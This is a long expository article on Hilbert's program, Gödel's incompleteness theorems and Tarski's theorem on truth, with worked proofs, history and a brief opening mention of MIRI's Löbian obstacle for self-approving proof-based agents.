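# Hilbert's program, Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the origins of the Löbian obstacle

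## What did Hilbert set out to prove, and by what means?

Hilbert's program is a project in the foundations of mathematics that the German mathematician David Hilbert (1862–1943) launched in the early 1920s. He wanted to write all of mathematics in an exact symbolic language and then prove, by reasoning too elementary for anyone to dispute, that no contradiction can follow from its axioms. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems, which most logicians take to show that the program cannot succeed in its original form. The attempt nevertheless created proof theory, the branch of logic that studies proofs as mathematical objects. From 2013, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, encountered the limits Gödel had found when they asked how a software agent that acts only on what it can prove could approve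 a successor as strong as itself. They named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb, whose theorem is closely related to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### The quarrel over the infinite

In the late nineteenth century mathematicians learned from Georg Cantor's set theory to treat infinite collections as finished objects, and Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from similar principles. In 1902 Bertrand Russell told Frege that his principles led to a contradiction. Frege's axioms implied that there is a set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set would be a member of itself exactly if it were not, so the axioms were inconsistent.

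Hilbert had worried about consistency before that. He showed that the axioms of geometry are consistent if the theory of the reals is, by reading "point" as "pair of real numbers", so that a contradiction in geometry would yield one in the theory of the reals. This left open whether the theory of the reals is itself consistent. In his 1900 list of 23 open problems, he therefore asked for a direct proof that it is, one that does not rely on the consistency of another theory.

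The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proposed a harsher remedy, intuitionism. It holds that to claim a number exists, one must be able to construct it, and that the law of excluded middle fails for infinite totalities. On this view, one cannot assume that either every number has a given property or some number lacks it, because no one can check every number. Mathematicians would have to give up a good deal of ordinary analysis (the theory of real numbers and functions). When Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl sided with Brouwer and announced a "new foundational crisis", Hilbert answered with three talks in Hamburg in the summer of 1921. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* dates the mature program from these talks. The plan was to write classical mathematics, including excluded middle, as a formal system and then prove that system consistent by what Hilbert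 called finitary reasoning.

### Formal systems and what one can ask of them

A formal system, or theory, is a language with axioms and rules of inference, all explicit enough for a computer to check whether something is a proof. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier ones. The usual rule is modus ponens, by which B follows from A and A → B.

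A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a formula and its negation. Since anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, it is enough that the system does not prove 0 = 1. A system is *complete* if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. A sound system is consistent, because a sentence and its negation are never both true, but a consistent system need not be sound. For example, a system whose only axiom about numbers is "every number equals 0" is consistent, since the axiom holds in a structure containing only 0, but the axiom is false of the numbers. Weyl pressed this point in 1925 when he asked why securing the consistency of analysis, as Hilbert set out to do, should give anyone a reason to believe analysis.

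The standard theory of the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic (PA). With x′ for the number after x, its axioms include

- 0 ≠ x′
- x′ = y′ → x = y
- x + 0 = x
- x + y′ = (x + y)′

together with two similar axioms for multiplication and, for every formula A, the induction axiom

[A(0) ∧ ∀x (A(x) → A(x′))] → ∀x A(x).

To prove 1 + 1 = 2 one calculates 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′ = 0′′.

Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) is much weaker. It has no quantifiers, that is, no "for all" and no "there exists", and it allows induction only for formulas without them. It has a symbol for each primitive recursive function. These are the functions that one can build up from trivial ones by substitution and by pairs of equations of the form

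f(0, m) = g(m),  f(n′, m) = h(n, m, f(n, m)),

where g and h are already available. Multiplication, for example, comes from addition by 0 × m = 0 and n′ × m = (n × m) + m.

Logicians also sort sentences by the kind of search they describe. A Σ1 sentence asserts that some search succeeds, as in "there is a prime greater than 2¹²⁷ − 1". If it is true, a program that tries one candidate after another will eventually halt, and the successful check can be written out as a proof in PA. A Π1 sentence asserts that a check never fails. An example is Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and p with p > 2 satisfy aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ. A single counterexample would refute it, but no finite number of checks would prove it. The consistency of a theory T can also be expressed as a Π1 sentence, Con(T), which states that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T.

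### Real and ideal statements

In *On the infinite*, Hilbert (1926) began with the reasoning that remains when one does without completed infinities. He wrote numerals as strokes: 1, 11, 111. The equation 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 then means that 11 followed by 111 is the same figure as 111 followed by 11, which one can see by looking. Claims about a bounded range are also acceptable. "There is a prime between p + 1 and p! + 1" is short for a long but finite list of alternatives: p + 1 is prime, or p + 2 is prime, and so on up to p! + 1. But in Hilbert's view, dropping the upper bound and saying only "there is a prime greater than p" is a leap into the transfinite.

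Hilbert accepted general statements such as a + 1 = 1 + a as finitary, but only as hypothetical judgements, which assert something once a numeral is supplied for a. The denial of this equation, that some numeral violates it, has no finitary meaning. Hilbert therefore could not apply the law of excluded middle to such statements within finitary reasoning, and to that extent he agreed with Brouwer.

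Hilbert disagreed with Brouwer on how to respond to this. He proposed adding *ideal* statements, which have unrestricted quantifiers, to the *real* ones so that the ordinary laws of logic would hold throughout. Algebraists had similarly added √−1 to the numbers so that every polynomial equation would have roots, and geometers had added points at infinity so that any two lines in a plane would meet. Scholars disagree about which statements are real. Zach, in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, argues that Hilbert meant only variable-free formulas such as 2 + 3 = 5, while the philosopher Michael Detlefsen includes generalisations with free variables, such as a + 1 = 1 + a. The wider usage is more convenient here because it makes consistency a real statement.

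Ideal elements are legitimate if and only if they bring no contradiction into the old domain. In *The Foundations of Mathematics*, Hilbert (1927) argued that consistency is enough, using Fermat's theorem as the example. Let T be a theory that has ideal statements and can carry out every calculation with numerals. Suppose there is a finitary proof that T is consistent, and somebody has proved Fermat's theorem in T using infinite sets.

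1. Imagine that someone produces particular numerals with aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ.
2. The calculation that confirms the equation is finite, so one can write it out as a proof in T.
3. By substituting the same numerals into the general theorem, one obtains a proof in T of aᵖ + bᵖ ≠ cᵖ.
4. T then proves a formula and its negation, which the consistency proof rules out.
5. Hence nobody can produce such numerals.

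Each step is finitary, so the consistency proof turns any ideal proof of a real statement into a finitary proof of it, and ideal methods cannot prove a false real statement. This is a good reply to Weyl as far as real statements are concerned.

This does not extend to Σ1 sentences. Suppose T proves that a search succeeds when in fact it never does. Calculation refutes each candidate separately, but T need not prove that they all fail, so it may still be consistent. *Σ1-soundness*, which means proving no false Σ1 sentence, is therefore a stronger condition than consistency.

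### A finitary consistency proof in full

Hilbert and his assistant Paul Bernays proved the consistency of propositional logic, the logic of "not" and "if … then", in their lectures of 1917–18. *The Practice of Finitism* (Zach 2001) reconstructs the proof and lists the axioms that Hilbert used a few years later. In the axioms, A, B and C stand for any formulas. The rule of inference is modus ponens.

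Each letter has the value 1 (true) or 0 (false). ¬A has the opposite value to A, and A → B has the value 0 only when A is 1 and B is 0. The claim is that every axiom has the value 1 whatever values its letters take.

| Axiom | To have the value 0 it would need | But then |
|---|---|---|
| A → (B → A) | A = 1 and B → A = 0 | A = 0 |
| (A → (A → B)) → (A → B) | A = 1, B = 0 | the left side is 0, so the whole is 1 |
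| (A → (B → C)) → (B → (A → C)) | A = B = 1, C = 0 | the left side is 0, so the whole is 1 |
| (B → C) → ((A → B) → (A → C)) | A = 1, C = 0, A → B = 1 | B = 1, so B → C is 0 and the whole is 1 |
| A → (¬A → B) | A = 1 and ¬A = 1 | A = 0 |
| (A → B) → ((¬A → B) → B) | B = 0, A → B = 1, ¬A → B = 1 | A = 0 and ¬A = 0 |

Modus ponens preserves the property. If A and A → B always have the value 1, then so does B, because if B were ever 0, A → B would be 0 too. It follows, line by line, that every formula in a proof always has the value 1. A formula and its negation have opposite values, so they cannot both be provable, and the system is consistent.

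The argument uses two values, finite tables, and an induction along the steps of a proof that can be inspected. It also shows how Hilbert answered Henri Poincaré's old objection that mathematical induction could be justified only by mathematical induction. Hilbert distinguished induction on concrete, finite strings of signs from the far stronger induction axiom inside the system, but this left open whether the weaker kind would always be enough.

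### Epsilon substitution

The same method works for arithmetic without quantifiers, where one calculates both sides of each equation instead of consulting a table. It breaks down at "for all x", which nobody can calculate. Hilbert's way round this was the epsilon term. Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, works through it. The expression εₓA(x) stands for some number with the property A, if there is one. "There is an x with A(x)" becomes A(εₓA(x)), and "for all x, A(x)" becomes A(εₓ¬A(x)): even the likeliest counterexample has the property. Two kinds of axiom govern these terms:

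A(t) → A(εₓA(x)) and A(t) → εₓA(x) ≤ t.

With the second kind, which makes the term denote the *least* such number, one can derive induction.

Suppose a proof of 0 = 1 contains a single epsilon term. Replacing the term everywhere by 0 turns every formula in the proof into a numerical one, so one can calculate whether the axioms are true. If they are, 0 = 1 follows from truths by modus ponens, which is impossible. If not, the false axiom has the form A(t) → A(0), with A(t) true and A(0) false. One then tests 1, 2, 3 and so on up to the value of t, takes the least n for which A(n) is true, and replaces the epsilon term by n instead of 0. For example, if A(x) is "x > 2" and t is 7, replacing the term by 0 gives "7 > 2 → 0 > 2", which is false. The least n for which A(n) is true is 3, and both "7 > 2 → 3 > 2" and "7 > 2 → 3 ≤ 7" are true. After this one correction all the axioms are true, so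 again there can be no such proof.

Real proofs contain many epsilon terms, often nested, and a better guess for one may make the guess for another wrong, so the procedure has to backtrack. It handles only finite objects, but a consistency proof also requires proving that the procedure always stops, which was the difficult part.

Hilbert's student Wilhelm Ackermann thought his 1924 dissertation gave such an argument for analysis. But a footnote he added while correcting the printer's proofs restricted the substitutions so severely that the argument covered only a much weaker system. John von Neumann gave a corrected proof, but for a system without the induction axiom. Ackermann then devised a second procedure using some of von Neumann's ideas, and in April 1927 Bernays wrote that he had thought it through and believed it correct. At the 1928 Bologna congress, Hilbert announced that the consistency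 of number theory had been established and that the proof for analysis lacked only an elementary finiteness theorem.

In 1930 Hilbert's school mistakenly believed that it had a finitary consistency proof for first-order arithmetic. In March 1931, when Gödel's results were already known, von Neumann found an example in which the number of corrections depends on the numerical values substituted as well as on the structure of the terms. This revealed a gap in Ackermann's termination argument. As Murawski (2004) notes, Ackermann had proved the consistency of only a fragment of number theory.

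### What counts as finitary?

Hilbert gave examples of finitary reasoning but never defined it. The most influential proposal, made by William Tait in 1981, is that the finitary functions are exactly the primitive recursive ones and the finitary theorems are those of primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). Tait argued that such reasoning is the minimum that all non-trivial thinking about numbers presupposes, so a critic has no better starting point from which to challenge it. His argument does not rely on any special intuition of signs.

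Others draw the line lower than Tait. Charles Parsons takes Hilbert's talk of intuition seriously and concludes that even exponentiation is not finitary. *From foundations to applications* (2026) reports that Mihai Ganea stops at the Kalmár elementary functions, which include exponentiation but not every primitive recursive function. Parsons's limit is hard to accept as history, since Hilbert and Bernays both treated exponentiation as finitary. But Tait's limit does not quite fit their practice either. Ackermann's dissertation used a procedure that is not primitive recursive, and Hilbert praised its methods as finite. Zach leaves open whether they noticed that the procedure was not primitive recursive, and whether they would have objected.

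Georg Kreisel held that finitist reasoning extends beyond PRA. On his account, a finitist who has shown by finitary means that PRA proves every instance A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on may add "A(x) for all x" as an axiom and continue from there. Repeating this step yields exactly the functions that PA can prove to be defined everywhere. Tait objected that the step assumes trust in PRA as a whole. In his view, a finitist can accept each primitive recursive definition individually but cannot formulate the claim that all of them are valid, because that claim involves the general notion of a function. Löb's theorem depends on the same distinction between accepting each theorem a system proves and accepting that everything it proves is true.

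The choice among these four proposals matters less to the fate of the program than one might expect. None of them goes beyond PA, so on any of them PA could reproduce any finitary proof of its own consistency. Gödel at first hoped that finitary methods could go further. According to *Some Unpublished Letters by Gödel and von Neumann in the Fraenkel Archive* (2023), he thought that finitism cannot in principle be defined and that there might be finitary proofs that no given formal system captures, but von Neumann disagreed.

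### Did Hilbert doubt that mathematics was consistent?

Franks (2005), in *David Hilbert's Naturalism*, disputes the usual story that the paradoxes shook Hilbert's confidence and the program restored it. In the Hamburg lectures Hilbert said that all mathematical experience speaks for the consistency of analysis and that Weyl was "seeing ghosts". He rejected Weyl's philosophy because it blocked the way to analysis, and did not try to refute it. Franks argues that Hilbert wanted to show that mathematics needs no philosophical support, by settling the question of its consistency as a mathematical problem. On this reading, formalism and finitism are rules of method. Hilbert strips the formulas of meaning so that no theory of meaning can enter the proof, and he restricts the means of proof so that the argument is not circular and his critics can accept it.

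Some of what Hilbert wrote fits poorly with this reading. In the same lectures he said that without a special proof one can never be certain in advance that the axioms are consistent. Franks replies that Hilbert wanted such a proof to free mathematics from dependence on anyone's philosophy, not to settle a doubt of his own. That is persuasive about Hilbert's confidence. Franks is less persuasive in calling the appeal to intuition a "strategic advertisement", because Hilbert repeated the passage about immediately given signs almost word for word in four papers between 1922 and 1931, and described it as the basic philosophical position that all scientific thinking requires. Still, if Franks is right about the aim, the lack of a finitary consistency proof would undermine only the claim that mathematics is self-supporting, and would be no reason to doubt mathematics itself.

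## How do Gödel's incompleteness theorems work?

Gödel came upon his theorems in 1930 while trying to advance Hilbert's program by proving analysis consistent relative to arithmetic. As Zach recounts in *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’*, Gödel needed to define, within arithmetic, what makes an arithmetical sentence true, and reasoning like that of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") convinced him that no such definition exists. He could, however, define within arithmetic which sentences are provable in a given formal system. The true sentences therefore can't be the same as the provable ones, so if a system proves only true sentences, there are some true sentences it doesn't prove.

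This argument does not identify any particular unproved truth. It also relies on the notion of truth, which some members of the Vienna Circle, the group of philosophers whose meetings Gödel had attended, thought suspect or even meaningless. The proof he published in 1931 avoids the notion and constructs the unproved sentence. It leads to two theorems about any formal system T that contains some elementary arithmetic:

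- *First incompleteness theorem.* If T is consistent, there is a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes.
- *Second incompleteness theorem.* If T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T).

The American logician J. Barkley Rosser proved this form of the first theorem in 1936. Gödel's original version assumed something stronger than consistency.

### Turning formulas into numbers

PA has no words for formulas or proofs, only for numbers. Gödel therefore gave every formula a code number, now known as its Gödel number. For a miniature version, let 0 have the number 1, the successor sign ′ the number 2, and = the number 3. To code a string of signs, take the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on in order, raise each to the number of the corresponding sign, and multiply:

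- 0 = 0 has the code 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270.
- 0 = 0′, which is the false equation 0 = 1, has the code 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ × 7² = 13,230.

Every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way, so one can recover the string from its code. The exponents in 270 are 1, 3 and 1, which spell out 0 = 0. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so the same method works with the codes of the formulas as exponents. A one-line proof consisting of 0 = 0 has the code 2²⁷⁰, a number with 82 digits. Real proofs have enormous codes, but nobody has to calculate them. Other codings would also work, as long as a program can translate in both directions.

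### Proof-checking as arithmetic

Under such a coding, operations on strings become calculations on numbers. For example, reading the third sign of a formula means finding the exponent of 5 in its code. In *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (1931), Gödel built a chain of 46 definitions using such calculations. It starts with "x is divisible by y" and "x is prime", passes through "x is a formula", substitution and "x is an axiom", and reaches "x is a proof of y" at number 45. The first 45 are primitive recursive, because every search they involve has an upper bound fixed in advance. The exception is number 46, "x is provable", which means that a proof exists somewhere among all the numbers, with no bound on the search.

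Gödel then sketched a proof that the system can carry out every such check. For each primitive recursive relation, there is a formula that the system can prove for any specific numbers that stand in the relation and refute for any that do not. Let Proof(x, y) be the formula for "x codes a proof in T of the formula with code y".

PA has signs only for addition and multiplication, but the coding uses powers. When Gödel first announced his result, he was still representing formulas as sequences of numbers, which a system with sets can handle directly. Von Neumann asked him whether there were also undecidable sentences about plain numbers. Gödel found that two numbers n and d can encode a finite sequence whose k-th term is the remainder when n is divided by 1 + kd. For example, the pair 23 and 2 gives the divisors 3, 5 and 7, which leave the remainders 2, 3 and 2. The Chinese remainder theorem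 guarantees a suitable pair for every finite sequence. PA can therefore express "2³ = 8" using only addition and multiplication, as the claim that some pair yields a sequence that begins with 1, doubles at each step and has 8 as its fourth term.

With ⌜φ⌝ for the numeral of the code of φ, provability is now easy to define:

□φ is the sentence ∃x Proof(x, ⌜φ⌝).

Con(T) is ¬□(0 = 1). In the miniature coding, it states that no number codes a proof whose last line has the code 13,230.

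□φ is a Σ1 sentence, so if T proves φ, T can also prove □φ by checking the proof of φ. If T does not prove φ, it can prove of any given number that the number does not code a proof of φ. But it does not follow that T proves the general statement ¬□φ, and the first theorem depends on this gap.

### The diagonal lemma

The remaining ingredient is a way to make a sentence refer, in effect, to itself. The diagonal lemma states that for every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that

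T proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

The proof is short. This version simplifies the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* by writing substitution as a function.

1. Let sub(m, n) be the code of the formula that results from taking the formula with code m and putting the numeral for n in place of its variable x. This is a mechanical operation, so T can calculate its values.
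2. Let B(x) be the formula A(sub(x, x)), and let k be its code.
3. Let D be the sentence B(k), which is A(sub(k, k)).
4. By definition, sub(k, k) is the code of what results from putting k for x in the formula with code k. That formula is B(x), so the result is B(k), which is D.
5. T can carry out this calculation and so proves sub(k, k) = ⌜D⌝. Putting equals for equals in D, it proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

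The same trick works in English, as in this instruction: Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Applying it to the quoted phrase reproduces the whole instruction, although no part of the instruction contains a complete copy of the whole. The steps are easy to check, but it is hard to imagine inventing them. The MIT lecture notes *Gödel’s First Incompleteness Theorem* explain the invention only by saying that Gödel "was able to see seven or eight moves ahead".

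Gödel proved only the case he needed, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap apparently found the general lemma in 1934. The lemma guarantees only that D and A(⌜D⌝) provably have the same truth value, which is all the proofs below use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* therefore warns against taking literally the common description of D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property A.

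### The first theorem

Applied to "x is not the code of a provable sentence", the lemma yields a sentence G such that

T proves G ↔ ¬□G.

Suppose first that T proves G. Then some number codes the proof, and T proves that it does, so T proves □G. But from G and the equivalence, T also proves ¬□G, so T is inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G.

Now suppose that T proves ¬G. By the equivalence, T also proves □G, the claim that some number codes a proof of G. If T is consistent, no such number exists, by the first half of the argument, so T has proved a false Σ1 sentence. Σ1-soundness rules this out, but consistency alone does not.

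Gödel wanted a condition that did not mention truth, so for this second half he assumed ω-consistency. A theory is ω-consistent if, for every formula A(x), it does not prove ∃x A(x) while refuting each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. A consistent T that proved □G would violate this condition with Proof(x, ⌜G⌝) as A(x). The argument needs ω-consistency only for formulas whose instances a calculation can check, and this restricted condition is equivalent to Σ1-soundness.

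If T is consistent, G is also true, because G is true exactly when T does not prove it. In Hilbert's terms, G is a real statement in the wider sense. T proves every instance of G but not the generalisation itself. Hilbert had assumed in 1928 that the standard axioms for arithmetic were complete.

G is true only if T is consistent. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that minds are not machines because people can see the truth of a sentence that a given machine cannot prove. The usual criticism is that he overlooked the condition of consistency. To see that G is true, people have to know that the machine's system is consistent, and there is little reason to suppose that they can always tell when the system is complicated.

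### Rosser's sentence

Rosser replaced the stronger assumption with plain consistency by comparing the codes of proofs. A Rosser sentence R is provably equivalent to the claim that for every proof of R there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code. The diagonal lemma supplies such a sentence.

Suppose T is consistent and proves R, by a proof with code n. No number below n codes a proof of ¬R, and T can prove this case by case. T therefore proves that the claim fails for n, and so refutes R, which contradicts its consistency.

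Suppose instead that T proves ¬R, by a proof with code m. If T is consistent, no number up to m codes a proof of R, and T can again prove this by checking each number. T therefore proves that for any proof of R, there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code, namely m. This statement is equivalent to R in T, so T also proves R and is inconsistent after all. Each half of the argument requires only a bounded search, so Rosser doesn't need Σ1-soundness.

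### The second theorem

The first half of Gödel's proof established that if T is consistent, it does not prove G. The second theorem comes from carrying out that reasoning inside T. Gödel only sketched this step, and promised details in a sequel that he never wrote. Hilbert and Bernays published the first full proof in 1939, using a rather awkward list of properties of the provability formula. Löb later replaced these with three derivability conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states for PA. For all sentences φ and ψ:

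- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- D2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because T can check any actual proof. D2 expresses the fact that joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as a last line gives a proof of ψ. D3 is the formal counterpart of D1. T itself proves that whenever there is a proof of φ, there is also a proof that φ is provable. D3 is by far the hardest of the three to establish, and doing so for PA takes about a dozen pages, according to the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*.

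With these conditions, the derivation takes eight lines. The first uses the fact that ¬□G amounts to □G → 0 = 1.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | G → (□G → 0 = 1) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(G → (□G → 0 = 1)) | line 1 and D1 |
| 3 | □G → □(□G → 0 = 1) | line 2 and D2 |
| 4 | □G → (□□G → □(0 = 1)) | line 3 and D2 |
| 5 | □G → □□G | D3 |
| 6 | □G → □(0 = 1) | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | Con(T) → ¬□G | line 6, reversed |
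| 8 | Con(T) → G | line 7 and diagonal lemma |

Line 7 is the first half of the first theorem, now proved in T. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G by line 8, but a consistent T does not prove G. Gödel pointed out that the argument is constructive, so one could convert any proof of Con(T) in T step by step into a contradiction in T.

The converse of line 8 is also provable. If T were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including G, so ¬□G implies Con(T). So G, the sentence from the diagonal lemma, is equivalent within T to Con(T), the sentence Hilbert wanted to prove.

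Unlike the first theorem, the second depends on how one expresses provability. Rosser counted φ as provable only if it has a proof and no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code. For a consistent theory, this picks out the same sentences as □. Yet T can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in this sense. T has a proof of 0 ≠ 1 with some code m and can prove that no number up to m codes a proof of 0 = 1, and a proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code would not count. This gives no assurance that T is consistent, because the definition would exclude 0 = 1 even if T were inconsistent. The second theorem does not apply to Rosser's formula, which fails to satisfy all three conditions.

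The conditions also don't guarantee that a formula expresses provability. For example, "x codes a sentence" satisfies them all, according to an exercise in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. For that formula, the theorem implies only that a consistent T cannot prove that 0 = 1 is not a sentence. The second theorem's significance for Hilbert's program depends partly on whether Con(T), as defined above, is the right way to express consistency.

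### A proof of 0 = 1 that nobody can write down

If PA is consistent, then PA + ¬Con(PA), the theory obtained by adding ¬Con(PA) as an axiom, is also consistent, even though the new axiom is false. A contradiction in the new theory would give a proof of Con(PA) in PA, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. The new theory proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, but for each numeral 0, 1, 2 and so on, it also proves by calculation that this number does not code one.

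Gödel had proved in his 1929 dissertation that the axioms of any consistent first-order theory hold in some structure. PA + ¬Con(PA) therefore holds in some structure, which contains an element c that satisfies the formula for "x codes a proof of 0 = 1". Since c is none of 0, 1, 2 and so on, the structure is a *nonstandard model*. The element c comes after all the ordinary numbers, as do c − 1, c − 2 and so on, and there is no smallest nonstandard element. Induction still holds because no formula of PA separates the ordinary numbers from the others in the model. If someone tried to decode c into a proof, the signs would never end. The formula Proof(x, y) picks out real proofs only when x ranges over the ordinary numbers, and the axioms cannot restrict x to those numbers.

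The consistent theory PA + ¬Con(PA) has an axiom saying that PA is inconsistent. Every proof in PA is also a proof in this theory, so the theory proves its own inconsistency. Its Gödel sentence is equivalent to its consistency, so it refutes that sentence too. This is why Gödel needed a stronger assumption than consistency for the second half of the first theorem. PA + ¬Con(PA) is still incomplete, since it does not decide its Rosser sentence.

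### Conditions and misreadings

The theorems apply only if an algorithm can recognise the axioms of T. If every true sentence of arithmetic were an axiom, the theory would be complete, but no algorithm could check its proofs. T must also contain enough arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic, which has the axioms of PA without induction plus the statement that every number except 0 comes directly after another, is enough for the first theorem. The standard proofs of the second theorem need roughly the strength of PRA. T need not be about numbers, as long as one can translate this much arithmetic into its language, as one can for set theory. *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant* (Popescu and Traytel, 2021) uses a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, to analyse which assumptions are sufficient for the theorems and their variants.

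Some substantial theories do not meet these conditions. Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that the arithmetic of addition without multiplication is complete. Alfred Tarski showed that the first-order theory of the real numbers with both addition and multiplication is also complete. The reals include the whole numbers, but no formula in the theory defines which reals are whole numbers.

For each suitable system there is a truth that it does not prove, but any given truth is provable in some system, if only in one that has it as an axiom. For instance, T + Con(T) proves the Gödel sentence G of T, although it has a Gödel sentence of its own. Popular accounts often say, incorrectly, that Gödel discovered truths that no system can prove. The claim has some basis, however, because some arithmetical truths cannot be proved in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are more than enough for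 ordinary mathematics. Proving them would require principles that mathematicians do not now regard as unproblematic.

A proof of Con(PA) in PA would not have reassured anyone who doubted PA, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that asserts its own consistency. Similarly, PA + ¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency, but this is no reason to worry that it is inconsistent. The second theorem matters because of what it implies for weaker theories. PA proves everything PRA proves, so PRA cannot prove Con(PA). For the same reason, PA cannot prove the consistency of ZFC. The theorem thus excludes the kind of proof Hilbert wanted, which would establish a strong theory's consistency by weaker means, but it does not exclude a convincing consistency proof by other means.

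### Königsberg and after

Gödel told Carnap about the first theorem in Vienna on 26 August 1930, and on 7 September he mentioned it in a discussion at a conference in Königsberg. Von Neumann, who was in the audience, grasped its importance at once. On 20 November he wrote to Gödel that he had found a "remarkable" consequence, the unprovability of consistency. Gödel had already proved this as his second theorem, and the journal had received his paper containing it three days earlier. The paper appeared in January 1931.

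Others took longer. Bernays was keenly interested but at first had trouble following the argument. Still, Zach reports that by January 1931, two months before von Neumann found his counterexample, letters between Gödel, Bernays and von Neumann had made it clear that Ackermann's supposed consistency proof must contain an error. The set theorist Ernst Zermelo attacked the paper harshly and seems to have misunderstood it. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested that the theorems would not apply to his own system. Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved that system inconsistent, and since the theorems apply only to consistent systems, Church was right in that sense. Serious opposition among logicians ceased after Hilbert and Bernays published their detailed proof in 1939.

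Gödel wrote in his 1931 paper that the second theorem does not contradict Hilbert's viewpoint, since there might be finitary proofs that cannot be expressed in the formal system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Did the Incompleteness Theorems Refute Hilbert’s Program?*, he had informally given up this reservation by 1933.

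## Can a language define its own truth?

Gödel arrived at incompleteness by first discovering that arithmetic cannot define which of its own sentences are true. Tarski turned this into a theorem and built a general theory of truth around it. The theorem also limits what a theory can express about its own reliability, because the natural way to state that a theory is sound, "everything the theory proves is true", requires a predicate for "true".

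### Tarski's theorem

Suppose that some formula True(x) in the language of PA holds of exactly the codes of true sentences. Then for every sentence φ the equivalence

True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ

is true. Logicians call these equivalences T-sentences, and Tarski required any definition of truth to imply all of them.

1. Applied to ¬True(x), the diagonal lemma gives a sentence L such that PA proves L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝).
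2. PA is sound, so this equivalence is true.
3. By assumption, the T-sentence True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L is true as well.
4. It follows that True(⌜L⌝) holds exactly if it does not, which is impossible. So there is no such formula.

By similar reasoning, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves all the T-sentences for a formula of its own language.

Provability is definable, and the same steps do not produce a contradiction when applied to it. Replacing True with □ in line 1 gives Gödel's sentence G, but line 3 would require □G ↔ G. That equivalence is false if PA is consistent, because G is then true but unprovable. Every □φ is a Σ1 sentence, whereas the truth of an arithmetical sentence can depend on any number of nested quantifiers.

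### Truth up to a fixed complexity

Arithmetic can nevertheless define truth for limited classes of sentences, using formulas called *partial truth predicates*. If a sentence has no unbounded quantifiers, a finite calculation decides whether it is true, and a formula Tr₀(x) can express that the result is "true". A Σ1 sentence has the form ∃y A(y), where A has no unbounded quantifiers. It is true exactly when A(n) is true for some number n, so we can define Tr₁, the truth predicate for Σ1 sentences, by adding a "there exists" to Tr₀. A Σ2 sentence has the form ∃y ∀z B(y, z), where B has no unbounded quantifiers. It is true exactly when, for some n, the Σ1 sentence ∃z ¬B(n, z) is not true, so we can define Tr₂ from Tr₁. The same method gives a truth predicate Trₖ for the Σk sentences, for every k.

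The diagonal lemma also applies to ¬Trₙ(x), but the sentence it produces is not Σn. Trₙ does not hold of that sentence, so it is true.

The partial predicates cannot be joined into one. "For some n, Trₙ(x)" is not a formula of PA, because n is a label for a whole formula and PA can quantify only over numbers. The formulas also gain quantifiers at every step, so no finite formula contains them all. A single formula that covered every case would define truth for all of arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out. But each proof in PA contains only finitely many formulas, so one Trₙ is always enough for it. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) relies on such predicates in its selector proofs, which supply a separate proof for each instance of a general claim.

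### A hierarchy of languages

Tarski defined truth for one language in another, richer one. The language of arithmetic, L₀, has no truth predicate. L₁ adds a predicate True₁ for the sentences of L₀, L₂ adds True₂ for the sentences of L₁, and so on. In "It is true that it is true that 2 + 2 = 4", the outer predicate is True₂ and the inner one is True₁. A sentence of L₁ equivalent to the claim that it is not true₁ leads to no contradiction. It is not true₁ because it does not belong to L₀, so the claim is correct and the sentence is true₂.

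This works for formal languages but describes ordinary speech poorly. The philosopher Saul Kripke (1975) objected in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, "Surely our language contains just one word 'true'". A defender can reply that the word is ambiguous and that each speaker silently attaches a subscript showing its level. Kripke answered with an example from the Watergate scandal. Suppose that John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and that Nixon asserts the same about Dean. Each means to include the other's assertion, so each man's "false" would need a higher level than the other's, which is impossible. Yet people can often work out who is right. If Dean has said one true thing about Watergate, Nixon's assertion is false. If everything else Nixon has said about it is false too, Dean's is true.

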